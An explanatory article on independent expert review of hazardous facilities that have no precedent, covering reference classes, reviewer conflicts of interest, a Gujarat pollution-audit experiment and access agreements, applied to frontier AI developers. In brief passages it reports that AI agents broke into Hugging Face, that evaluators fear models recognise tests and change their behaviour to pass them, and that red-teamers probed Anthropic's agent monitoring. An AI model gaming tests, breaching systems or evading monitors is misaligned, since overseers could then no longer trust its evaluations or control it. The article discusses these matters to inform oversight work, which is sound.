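# Independent expert review of hazardous facilities that have no precedent

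## What changes when a hazardous facility has nothing to be compared with

An independent expert review of a hazardous facility is an examination of a dangerous plant, laboratory or machine by specialists who neither own nor run it. Governments commission these reviews before they license or pay for something that could hurt a lot of people, and sometimes the operator (the organisation that builds or runs the facility) commissions one. The reviewers study the facility directly or check the operator's own assessment. They report to whoever decides whether the facility opens, keeps running or changes.

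Expert review of hazardous facilities rests mostly on precedent. For example, a reviewer might assess a new cold store that uses ammonia as its refrigerant. Industry has used ammonia for cooling for well over a century, so engineers know which seals leak and how far the gas drifts, and they have written codes for pipework, relief valves and ventilation based on that experience. The reviewer compares the drawings with the code, estimates the average risk from accidents at similar stores, and then asks whether anything about this one, such as a school across the road, makes it worse than average. Reviewers can still disagree about a lot, but they have that estimate to start from.

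A first-of-a-kind facility is one whose main hazardous process nobody has run before at that scale or in that form, so its reviewers have no accident rate to start from. The safety margins in a code are largely based on past failures, so a code borrowed from another industry may guard against the wrong ones. Reviewers also have no long accident record to use as a checklist, and depend on somebody having thought of each failure in advance. This is arguably the most serious loss, because reviewers can see when a number is missing from the analysis but have no sign that it omits a failure nobody imagined.

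### The basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. A tank of ammonia is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk means the possible harms together with their likelihood and size.

A quantitative risk assessment calculates how often to expect accidents of each severity. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an event that could start an accident by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a site loses mains power twice a year, the backup generator fails to start once in 100 tries and the emergency ventilation fails once in 50, then all three failures happen together 2 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.0004 times a year, or once in 2,500 years. This assumes that the generator and the ventilation fail independently, but a flood could disable both. The analyst repeats the calculation for every sequence of failures and adds up the frequencies of those that lead to the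 same degree of harm. The inputs normally come from the records of similar equipment, so the method is hard to apply when there is none.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. A quantitative risk assessment can be part of the evidence, but the safety case also has to include reasons to believe the figures.

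### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of comparable cases whose record an analyst uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The existing ammonia stores are one. The difficulty is that any facility belongs to many classes at once, and its apparent risk depends on which of them the analyst picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Imagine a plant that will make rocket propellant by an untried process, and suppose (the figures are invented) that the records look like this:

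| Class to which the plant belongs | Serious accidents on record | Rate per plant-year | Chance of at least one in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 4 in 2,000 plant-years | 0.002 | 3% |
| Explosives and propellant factories | 3 in 300 plant-years | 0.01 | 14% |
| Plants built around an untried process | 1 in 20 plant-years | 0.05 | 54% |

The plant belongs to all three classes, and the arithmetic is correct. An operator could therefore honestly quote the top row, and a worried neighbour the bottom one.

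Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two questions. The first is metaphysical, and asks which figure is the plant's true probability of an accident. Hájek answers that probability is always conditional on a description, so the three figures do not conflict, because each is conditional on a different description of the plant. The second is about knowledge, and asks which of these probabilities should guide what people do. Hájek concedes that this second question remains, and it is the one a reviewer faces.

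Asking experts for their degrees of belief instead of counting accidents does not help either. Hájek argues that the main rival theories of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, which people often treat as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as a rate of occurrence in a class. He argues that the versions of those theories that avoid the problem leave it unclear why probability should guide action at all. An expert who offers a hunch about the propellant plant has also decided, perhaps without noticing, what the plant resembles.

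Narrowing the reference class to fit the plant more closely leaves fewer cases to learn from, and the narrowest class contains only the plant itself, which has no history. Even ten plant-years without an accident cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, an accident rate of about one in four per year. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer. But it accepts that they cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what reviewers of a single unprecedented plant face.

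When people say that a facility has "no reference class", they usually mean that no available class is similar enough to trust. Reviewers should defend that judgement by naming the classes they considered and explaining why each one fails. This often turns up something usable, because a facility with no precedent as a whole may still have partial precedents, such as records from a component, a pilot plant, an earlier system or a natural process that resembles part of it.

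### Three things that can be new

A facility can be unprecedented in its process, its scale or the harm it could do. Unprecedented scale is often the easiest to handle. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reports that the artificial intelligence company xAI installed 59 natural gas turbines without federal air permits for Colossus 2, its data centre project near Memphis. An analyst who reviewed the figures for Reuters called it an unprecedented amount of off-grid gas power in one place. But gas turbines and the nitrogen oxides they emit are familiar, so Nicholas Mailloux, an air-quality researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, could still compare the site with other US gas plants. He put the output of roughly half the plant on a par with the top 25 gas plants in the country, according to International Business Times' *xAI's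 Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*.

That works because emissions add up, but not everything does. A large reaction vessel has less surface for its volume than a small one and sheds heat more slowly, so a reaction that was controllable in the laboratory can run away in the factory. The change in scale has then made the process itself new, and the small-scale record is misleading. Something similar may hold for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt helped to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a lack of good approaches for overseeing many agents working together.

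Novel harm is the hardest of the three, because the worst outcome has never happened, so there is no record from which to judge how large it could be. Familiar machinery is little reassurance if one failure could do more damage than anyone has seen.

Reviewers have met these kinds of novelty in different mixtures:

- At Tooele, Utah, the US Army burned nerve and mustard agents in one of the first full-scale incinerators for chemical weapons.
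- In Manhattan, Kansas, the US government built a high-containment laboratory for work on foot-and-mouth disease, which it had long confined to an island.
- Physicists at Brookhaven, near New York, and at CERN, near Geneva, had to answer the fear that their particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth.
- The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put figures on reactor meltdowns when commercial nuclear power had only a short operating record.
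- At Hanford, Washington, a treatment plant has the task of turning radioactive waste from plutonium production into glass.
- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks of 2026 on internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Review, inspection, audit and investigation

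Outsiders examine hazardous facilities for several purposes, and a reader who mixes them up will expect the wrong thing from a report.

In a regulatory inspection, officials use legal powers to check whether an operator is complying with the law or its licence. Compliance does not necessarily mean that a facility is harmless. Reuters reports that Mississippi's environmental regulators and xAI have argued in court that the Colossus 2 turbines need no permit because they are "mobile" and due to run on the site for less than a year. If the court agrees, its ruling will not change the air that people downwind breathe.

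A compliance audit compares what an operator does with a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party provides assurance that stated information is accurate, that an organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. They distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. The "frontier AI auditing" they propose includes both, so it is wider than a compliance audit and overlaps with review. They also insist that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards. A first-of-a-kind facility may not have one, in which case a clean audit can show only that the operator follows its own rules.

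Accident investigators start from an event and work backwards to its causes. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was an investigation of this kind. Three researchers spent two days on site at OpenAI, and two further invitations brought their total to six days, according to Mother Jones.

Independent review assesses harm that has not happened, often without a settled standard or a past event to work from. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report, which is a developer's account of the risks from its models and its reasons for judging them acceptable. In one section, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That finding is a criticism of the argument and leaves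 open whether the risk was high or low. Newspaper coverage of reviews tends to omit this distinction.

### AI training as a hazardous facility

A frontier AI training facility here means the computing site, training runs, staff and internal systems with which a developer builds its most capable models. It counts as hazardous because harm can begin inside it, before any customer uses a product. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, and that it can lead to harm even when the developer never releases the model.

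OpenAI now manages training in ways that resemble biosafety practice. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It keeps models inside several layers of software and network barriers and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is the operator's own account, so it is better evidence that OpenAI regards training as hazardous than that the barriers work. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports until he left, has said that AI developers lack the redundancy and rigour of nuclear power plants. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* also reports his view that a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. That view can't be checked against any record because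 the harm would be new.

The buildings that house AI models have precedents. Data centres have been around for decades, and Newman, in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development*, describes the consensus standards that govern how engineers design and run them. Dense racks and liquid cooling are making new data centres more complex, but a fire engineer or an air-quality specialist can still compare them with older ones. The unprecedented hazard comes mainly from the model, including what people use it to do and what it does on its own.

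An inspector can weigh a stock of nerve agent, but how dangerous an AI model is depends on its power, its use and who has access to it, as Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Distance protects people from a toxic cloud but not from a model that has reached the internet or that a thief has copied. The toxicity of nerve agent also doesn't change when an inspector is present, whereas evaluators told NPR they were concerned that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

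Models also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Last year's models are a partial precedent for this year's, but if that estimate is roughly right, the precedent is losing its value faster than it used to.

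A brief news search found no outside committee that has reviewed an AI training site as a physical facility, in the way that committees have reviewed incinerators and laboratories, but the search was far too limited to show that none exists. In Mississippi, the physical hazard of Colossus 2 was addressed through air permitting and then in a lawsuit. The state approved 41 permanent turbines three weeks after its only public hearing on the project, according to Reuters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a security analysis of AI data centres, which Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* summarises, but it covers such centres in general and examines no particular site. OpenAI has admitted outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the resources involved, which range from model checkpoints (saved copies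 of a model) and source code to conversations with staff but include no building or power plant. That emphasis is reasonable given where the hazard lies, though it leaves the physical plant to ordinary permitting.

### The order of the work

The steps of a review come in much the same order for an incinerator as for an AI developer. Whoever commissions the review decides what question it should answer and chooses the reviewers, who then agree with the operator on access, confidentiality and the right to publish. The reviewers look for ways the facility could fail before they look for partial precedents, because they can't tell which records matter until they know what could go wrong. Where there are no precedents, they estimate probabilities by other means and allow for the chance that their analysis is mistaken. They then test the operator's written safety argument. At an AI developer, they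 need evidence from inside the company to do this, and the models may have changed since the review began. Finally, they advise on whether to proceed and on what conditions.

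## Setting the question and choosing the reviewers

Whoever commissions a review has to choose the question and the reviewers. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair, because careful work by the reviewers can't make up for being asked the wrong question.

### Four questions a review can answer

Suppose the operator of the imaginary rocket propellant plant has calculated that a serious explosion will happen about once in 10,000 years. A commissioner could ask outside experts four different questions.

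The narrowest question is whether the operator's assessment is sound. To answer it, reviewers need the assessment, the data and calculations behind it, and enough skill with the methods to find the weak steps. They don't have to produce their own figure. If they find that the operator assumed without evidence that two safeguards were independent, they can report that its figure of once in 10,000 years lacks adequate support.

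Whether the plant is safe enough is a much bigger question. Answering it requires a criterion, such as a maximum yearly chance of death for the nearest resident. A legislature or regulator usually has to choose the criterion, because engineering can't settle how much risk the neighbours should bear. The reviewers then need their own estimate of the risk, or good reasons to adopt the operator's, and they have to look for failures that the operator left out. For this they need access to the design and the staff as well as to documents.

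A commissioner can also ask whether particular safeguards work, such as whether the blast wall would hold. Reviewers then have to test the safeguard, or examine somebody else's tests, under the conditions an accident would create. METR's *Featured Research* lists an example from March 2026, in which METR red-teamed (attacked to find weaknesses) the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The answer can be firm because the question is narrow, but it doesn't cover an accident that bypasses the safeguard.

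The last question is whether the benefits justify the risk. To answer it, reviewers need to know what the facility is for, who gains, who is exposed, and what the alternatives are, including building it elsewhere or not building it. Technical experts can explain this trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide it. If the facility is for research, they may also be among the people who gain most.

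A report on the operator's assessment does not establish whether the facility is safe, though readers often think it does. A careful operator might correctly calculate that its plant has a one in 50 chance of exploding each year, in which case the assessment is sound but the plant is dangerous. A plant can also be safe even though its careless operator is unable to show it. For the same reason, METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not establish how large the risk was.

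The commissioner's wording can lead readers to think a review covers more than it does. Congress called for an independent evaluation of the government's risk analyses for the Kansas animal disease laboratory, to ensure that planners had adequately identified and mitigated the risk. But the committee's task was narrower. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, it would judge only the risk assessment, not the safety of the laboratory. A legislator who remembered only Congress's aim could easily take a favourable report as a finding that the laboratory was safe.

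Commissioners can prevent some of this by writing the question as a single sentence that could be answered yes or no. It should specify the version of the design and, if the question concerns safety, the criterion to be met. Reviewers should list on the first page what they were not asked to judge. If the question is too narrow to help the decision-maker, reviewers should try to widen it before accepting the work, because afterwards they can only add a caveat.

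### Committees, boards and contracted panels

An ad hoc committee forms for one review and then disbands. The commissioner can choose members who suit the facility, and they have no long relationship with the operator to protect. But they start with little knowledge of the site, and nobody stays to check whether the operator followed their advice. The plan for the Kansas committee addressed the lack of site knowledge by involving the committee early. According to the National Academies, the committee would answer questions about the contractor's work plan before the risk assessment began, and would have four months to review the finished product. The committee could then catch a bad method before anyone had spent money on it, although reviewers who advise on a method must later judge work they helped shape.

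A standing board follows a facility or an industry for years. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for example, has reviewed nuclear reactor applications since the 1950s. Members of a standing board can remember what an operator promised last time and notice when the same weakness returns. They can also grow used to that weakness, and a board that approved an early design may be reluctant to admit that it missed something.

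A contracted panel, like the one that reviewed the risk assessment for the Tooele incinerator, is a group of specialists hired by the operator or a government department. It can start quickly, and the client can pay for months of detailed work that volunteers would not do. But the client may also control the scope, the report and the next contract. A long project may need more than one of these forms, such as a standing board to follow construction and an ad hoc committee for any question on which the board has already taken a position.

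The National Academies, the private nonprofit institution that convened the Kansas committee, have unusually explicit rules for choosing members. They need such rules because the agency under review often pays for the study, as the Department of Homeland Security did for the evaluation of its own risk assessment in Kansas. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a federal agency may use an Academies committee's advice only if no agency managed or controlled the committee and the Academies followed set procedures. These include publishing the members' names and short biographies and giving the public a chance to comment.

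The rules distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. A conflict is a financial or other interest, such as shares in the firm that is building the plant, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give somebody an unfair competitive advantage. The Academies must try to keep people with conflicts off the committee, and may appoint one only if the conflict is unavoidable and they promptly disclose it to the public. An engineer who has argued for years that these plants are safe has only a point of view and can serve, but the committee as a whole must be fairly balanced for its task.

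Members receive expenses but no fee, so they don't lose income by displeasing the sponsor. This favours academics and retired people, who can afford to work for nothing, and it limits how much hands-on work a committee can do. Before publication, the Academies send the draft to outside experts, whose names they withhold from the committee until the report appears. The committee has to respond to the experts' comments, and a separate monitor checks that the responses are adequate. This peer review is good at catching conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but much worse at catching something the operator never told the committee, because the outside experts mostly see the draft and not the facility.

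### When the experts built the thing

Conflict-of-interest rules are easiest to apply when many people have the relevant expertise. Thousands of engineers who have never met the owner of an ammonia store could review it. But when nobody has run a process before, the people who understand it best probably designed it, hope to use it or work for a competitor. Particle physicists who review a collider may have no money at stake but still have friends whose careers depend on it.

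AI developers and their evaluators draw on a similarly small group of experts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers with the people they assess. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add that assessors who once worked for a developer may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work there later. A commissioner who excluded everyone with a connection might end up with a panel the operator could easily mislead.

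One remedy is to mix disciplines. A statistician can find a bad inference in the propellant plant's risk assessment without knowing much about propellant, and a specialist in human error can ask what a tired operator would do at four in the morning. But the members need time to learn one another's terminology, and they may defer to the only person who understands the chemistry, leaving that person's judgment on it unchecked.

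Reviewers from other hazardous industries bring habits that a young field may lack, such as asking what happens when the main and backup power fail together. But their expectations of what can go wrong also come from those industries, so a nuclear engineer may look hard for equipment faults in an AI developer's safeguards and give too little thought to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

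The commissioner can also appoint a named critic to argue that the facility is more dangerous than the operator believes. Making objection a duty protects the critic socially. But the other members may leave all the doubting to that person and then discount the objections because the critic had to make them. The role works better if the critic can call for documents and publish a dissent. It also takes time, since some of the objections will be poor and the committee still has to answer them.

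Disclosing reviewers' conflicts of interest is easier than avoiding them, but less effective. NPR reports that several AI evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of an evaluation. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Readers who know this can treat a favourable finding with more caution, but they can't calculate how much more, and the relationships remain. Where a commissioner can find enough other experts, it seems better to question the insiders as witnesses and leave the judgement to people with less at stake. The drawback is that nobody in the closed discussion may notice when the committee has misunderstood the process.

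### What happened when the auditors no longer depended on the plants

Reviewers can meet every qualification rule and still have a reason to please the operator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that reason weakens. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where the High Court had introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons each year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

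The system's safeguards looked respectable. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Presumably, some auditors had skipped measurements and made up the readings.

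The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system and left the rest in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
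- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

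| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Backcheck readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old: plant chose and paid | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed: assigned, centrally paid and checked | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So better auditors joining the reformed system can't fully explain the improvement.

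About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

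Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also followed the plants for only two years and warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

The most useful lesson for expert committees is that the same auditors reported differently when the plant could no longer choose or pay them. Certification, rotation and the threat of punishment had not been enough. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors face the same conflict of interest in every market where the audited party hires them, although they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

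Reviewers of a first-of-a-kind facility cannot be paid for accuracy on the main question, at least within any useful time, because nobody can measure the annual chance of an accident that has never happened. By contrast, a second team can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later. Random assignment worked because many firms could do the same job, but few people understand a new process, and a random draw might leave out the one the committee most needs. Members of an unpaid committee are also more likely to worry about reputation, friendships and future access than about a lost fee.

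Some of the reform can still apply to facilities with no precedent. Someone other than the operator can choose the reviewers and control the review's funding. A second group can repeat a sample of the checkable steps, such as calculating how far a gas cloud would drift, without seeing the first group's answer. If the two groups disagree on these steps, the reader has good reason to distrust the parts that nobody can check.

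### Who chose and paid the AI evaluators in 2026

AI developers chose most of their own outside reviewers in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access close to that of its employees. It gave the work to Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which Anthropic justified by the importance and urgency of the work. The company under review therefore chose its reviewer and is paying for the review, the same arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the two companies' press releases. These ties don't show that Accenture's findings will be biased, but outsiders have no backcheck to test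 whether they are.

METR has dealt with the payment problem more strictly. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. CNBC reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach.

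Donors have become much more generous to METR. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Still, METR could probably withstand the loss of a developer's goodwill more easily than an evaluator that depends on fees could.

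METR still depends partly on developers' goodwill. They give it large amounts of free computing as tokens, the units of text in which they meter use of their models. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said of evaluators in general that developers grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Duflo and colleagues had noted that paying auditors from a central pool would still leave plants free to shop for a favourable one. Similarly, although METR refuses fees, a developer that dislikes its conclusions can invite another evaluator next time.

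The objection that developers pick their own reviewers is therefore about more than money. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators objected more broadly that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four, although the AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

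Developers can reply that someone had to start. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that safe development begins with what the companies do themselves, and Anthropic pointed out that it has called for regulation for years. Anthropic also accepts much of the criticism about money, and CNBC quotes its view that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. These replies are a fair defence of a first trial, but they get weaker each time a developer renews the arrangement.

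New laws won't necessarily change who chooses the reviewers. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission their own independent compliance auditors from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). California has chosen a framework for independent verification organisations. Official approval could make evaluators more competent, but Gujarat's regulator had also certified its auditors.

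Koivula and Tlaie propose something closer to the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors and move them to another developer after a set period. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Under their plan, developers would no longer pay assessors directly and would lose most of their choice of assessor. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the first money, so the nonprofit's independence would depend a lot on who then appoints its board. A developer could also still refuse to let the assessors in, unless a law or binding agreement required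 access.

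## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

Once a commissioner has chosen the reviewers, the reviewers have to agree with the operator on what they may see and publish. When a facility has no precedent, the operator holds nearly all the evidence about it. By contrast, if the owner of an ammonia store withheld its maintenance records, reviewers could still learn a lot from other stores.

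Suppose the operator of the propellant plant ran 40 pilot batches, three of which overheated, then changed the recipe and ran 25 more, none of which overheated (the figures are invented). It shows the reviewers only the last 25. The operator may believe that the earlier batches no longer matter. But nobody else has made this propellant, so the reviewers can't learn from another source that it sometimes overheats, and they won't know to ask about the earlier batches.

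### What to settle before the work starts

Reviewers usually have the most bargaining power before they start, when they can still decline. They should get written answers to at least these questions:

- Which documents can they read, and can they ask for others that those documents mention?
- Which systems can they test? The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach could not query the model involved, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.
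- Can they interview staff in private, and who picks the staff? An engineer may describe a near miss to a stranger but not in front of a manager.
- How long will they have on site, and do they get extra days if the operator is late with a document?
- Who provides the computing power? Reviewers of an AI model may need to run it thousands of times or search a huge number of records.
- What can the operator remove from the report before publication (its redaction right), and can the reviewers tell readers that it has done so?
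- When will the report come out? An operator with no deadline for its comments can delay a damaging report until the decision has been made.
- Whom can the reviewers alert if they find an urgent danger? Unless the confidentiality agreement makes an exception, a reviewer who warns the neighbours may be breaking a contract.

The operator will probably refuse some requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company. They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent, and they want independent mediation for disputes about access. An adverse inference is one of the few sanctions reviewers have, but its weight should depend on what the operator withholds. Reviewers learn nothing about explosions if the propellant plant won't hand over its burglar alarm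 codes, but they should count a refusal to show the early batch records heavily against it.

### What readers must take on trust at each level of access

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Higher levels require more time and deeper access.

| Level | Usual length | What reviewers can see | What readers must still take on trust |
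|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through a software interface and with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | The company's own statements, including that it has no undisclosed models and follows its written policies |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the reviewers |
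| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, the training data, internal messages about safety, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks |

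A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that reviewers spent three weeks testing a model and found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This could be true but misleading, because the company may be using a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness, such as a company quoting only its favourable test results, but it could miss a sophisticated fraud.

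The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

Readers learn little from a level alone, since two audits at AAL-2 could sample quite different things. Reviewers of any hazardous facility should therefore also list what they took on trust. METR did something close to this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It listed the non-public evidence it had considered, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public risk report and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark each conclusion that relied on such evidence.

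### Seven design questions for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, ask seven practical questions about the design of embedded assessments: what reviewers could examine, how they could gather information, how long the assessment could last, when it could take place, what terms could govern it, how reviewers could publish their findings, and whom they could warn about a serious concern.

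Charnock and colleagues recommend that a review cover at least three things: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions restrict those agents, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. Reviewers should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They should also get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. The developer would therefore have to justify withholding information, whereas a conventional contract would list what reviewers may see and exclude the rest.

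Under one proposal, assessments would run continuously, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. Periodic visits would be acceptable only as a temporary substitute. The two sides should agree in advance on access, the handling of sensitive information, and the reviewers' independence and legal protection.

Reviewers should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the reviewers would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would then publish how it plans to carry out the recommendations it accepts.

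Serious warnings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues would not have reviewers warn the government until a later stage, when assessments are more mature. This seems too cautious for a hazard that could spread beyond the company, because until then everyone who receives a warning would have ties to the company. Even a first agreement should allow reviewers to alert a public authority if the company fails to act on an immediate danger.

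The recommendations draw on two short pilots and on practice in industries such as banking and nuclear power. Nobody had run a continuous embedded assessment of an AI developer when the paper came out in September 2026, so the advice, though plausible, is largely untested.

### Why operators hold information back

AI developers mainly worry about their trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters the companies worried about reviewers taking proprietary information to rivals. Reviewers who work on site may also overhear things unrelated to their task.

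Secrecy can also protect the public. An attacker could use a detailed account of a developer's monitoring to evade it, and a leaked training method could help a competitor build dangerous models sooner. A careless review might therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Lawyers worry that volunteering for review may create evidence for a future lawsuit against the developer, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

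Other industries have found ways to let outsiders see secrets without taking them away. Charnock and colleagues give several examples:

- European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank, with read-only access to its systems.
- In patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers, cannot remove copies, and have every inspection logged.
- Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

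Reviewers should prefer restrictions like these, which control where information goes, to restrictions on what they may look at, because they can still find mistakes in a document they can't take home.

Whether the operator should have the power to approve individual team members is harder to judge. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each nuclear inspector it assigns there, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets. But an operator with the same power could use it to exclude the most capable critic. A reasonable compromise would limit objections to security risks and conflicts of interest, and let the reviewers publish how many people the operator rejected.

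Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before reviewers publish their findings. Such clauses might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but if developers used them often, the public would see mostly favourable reviews. A reviewer who accepts one should at least keep the right to announce that the developer withdrew.

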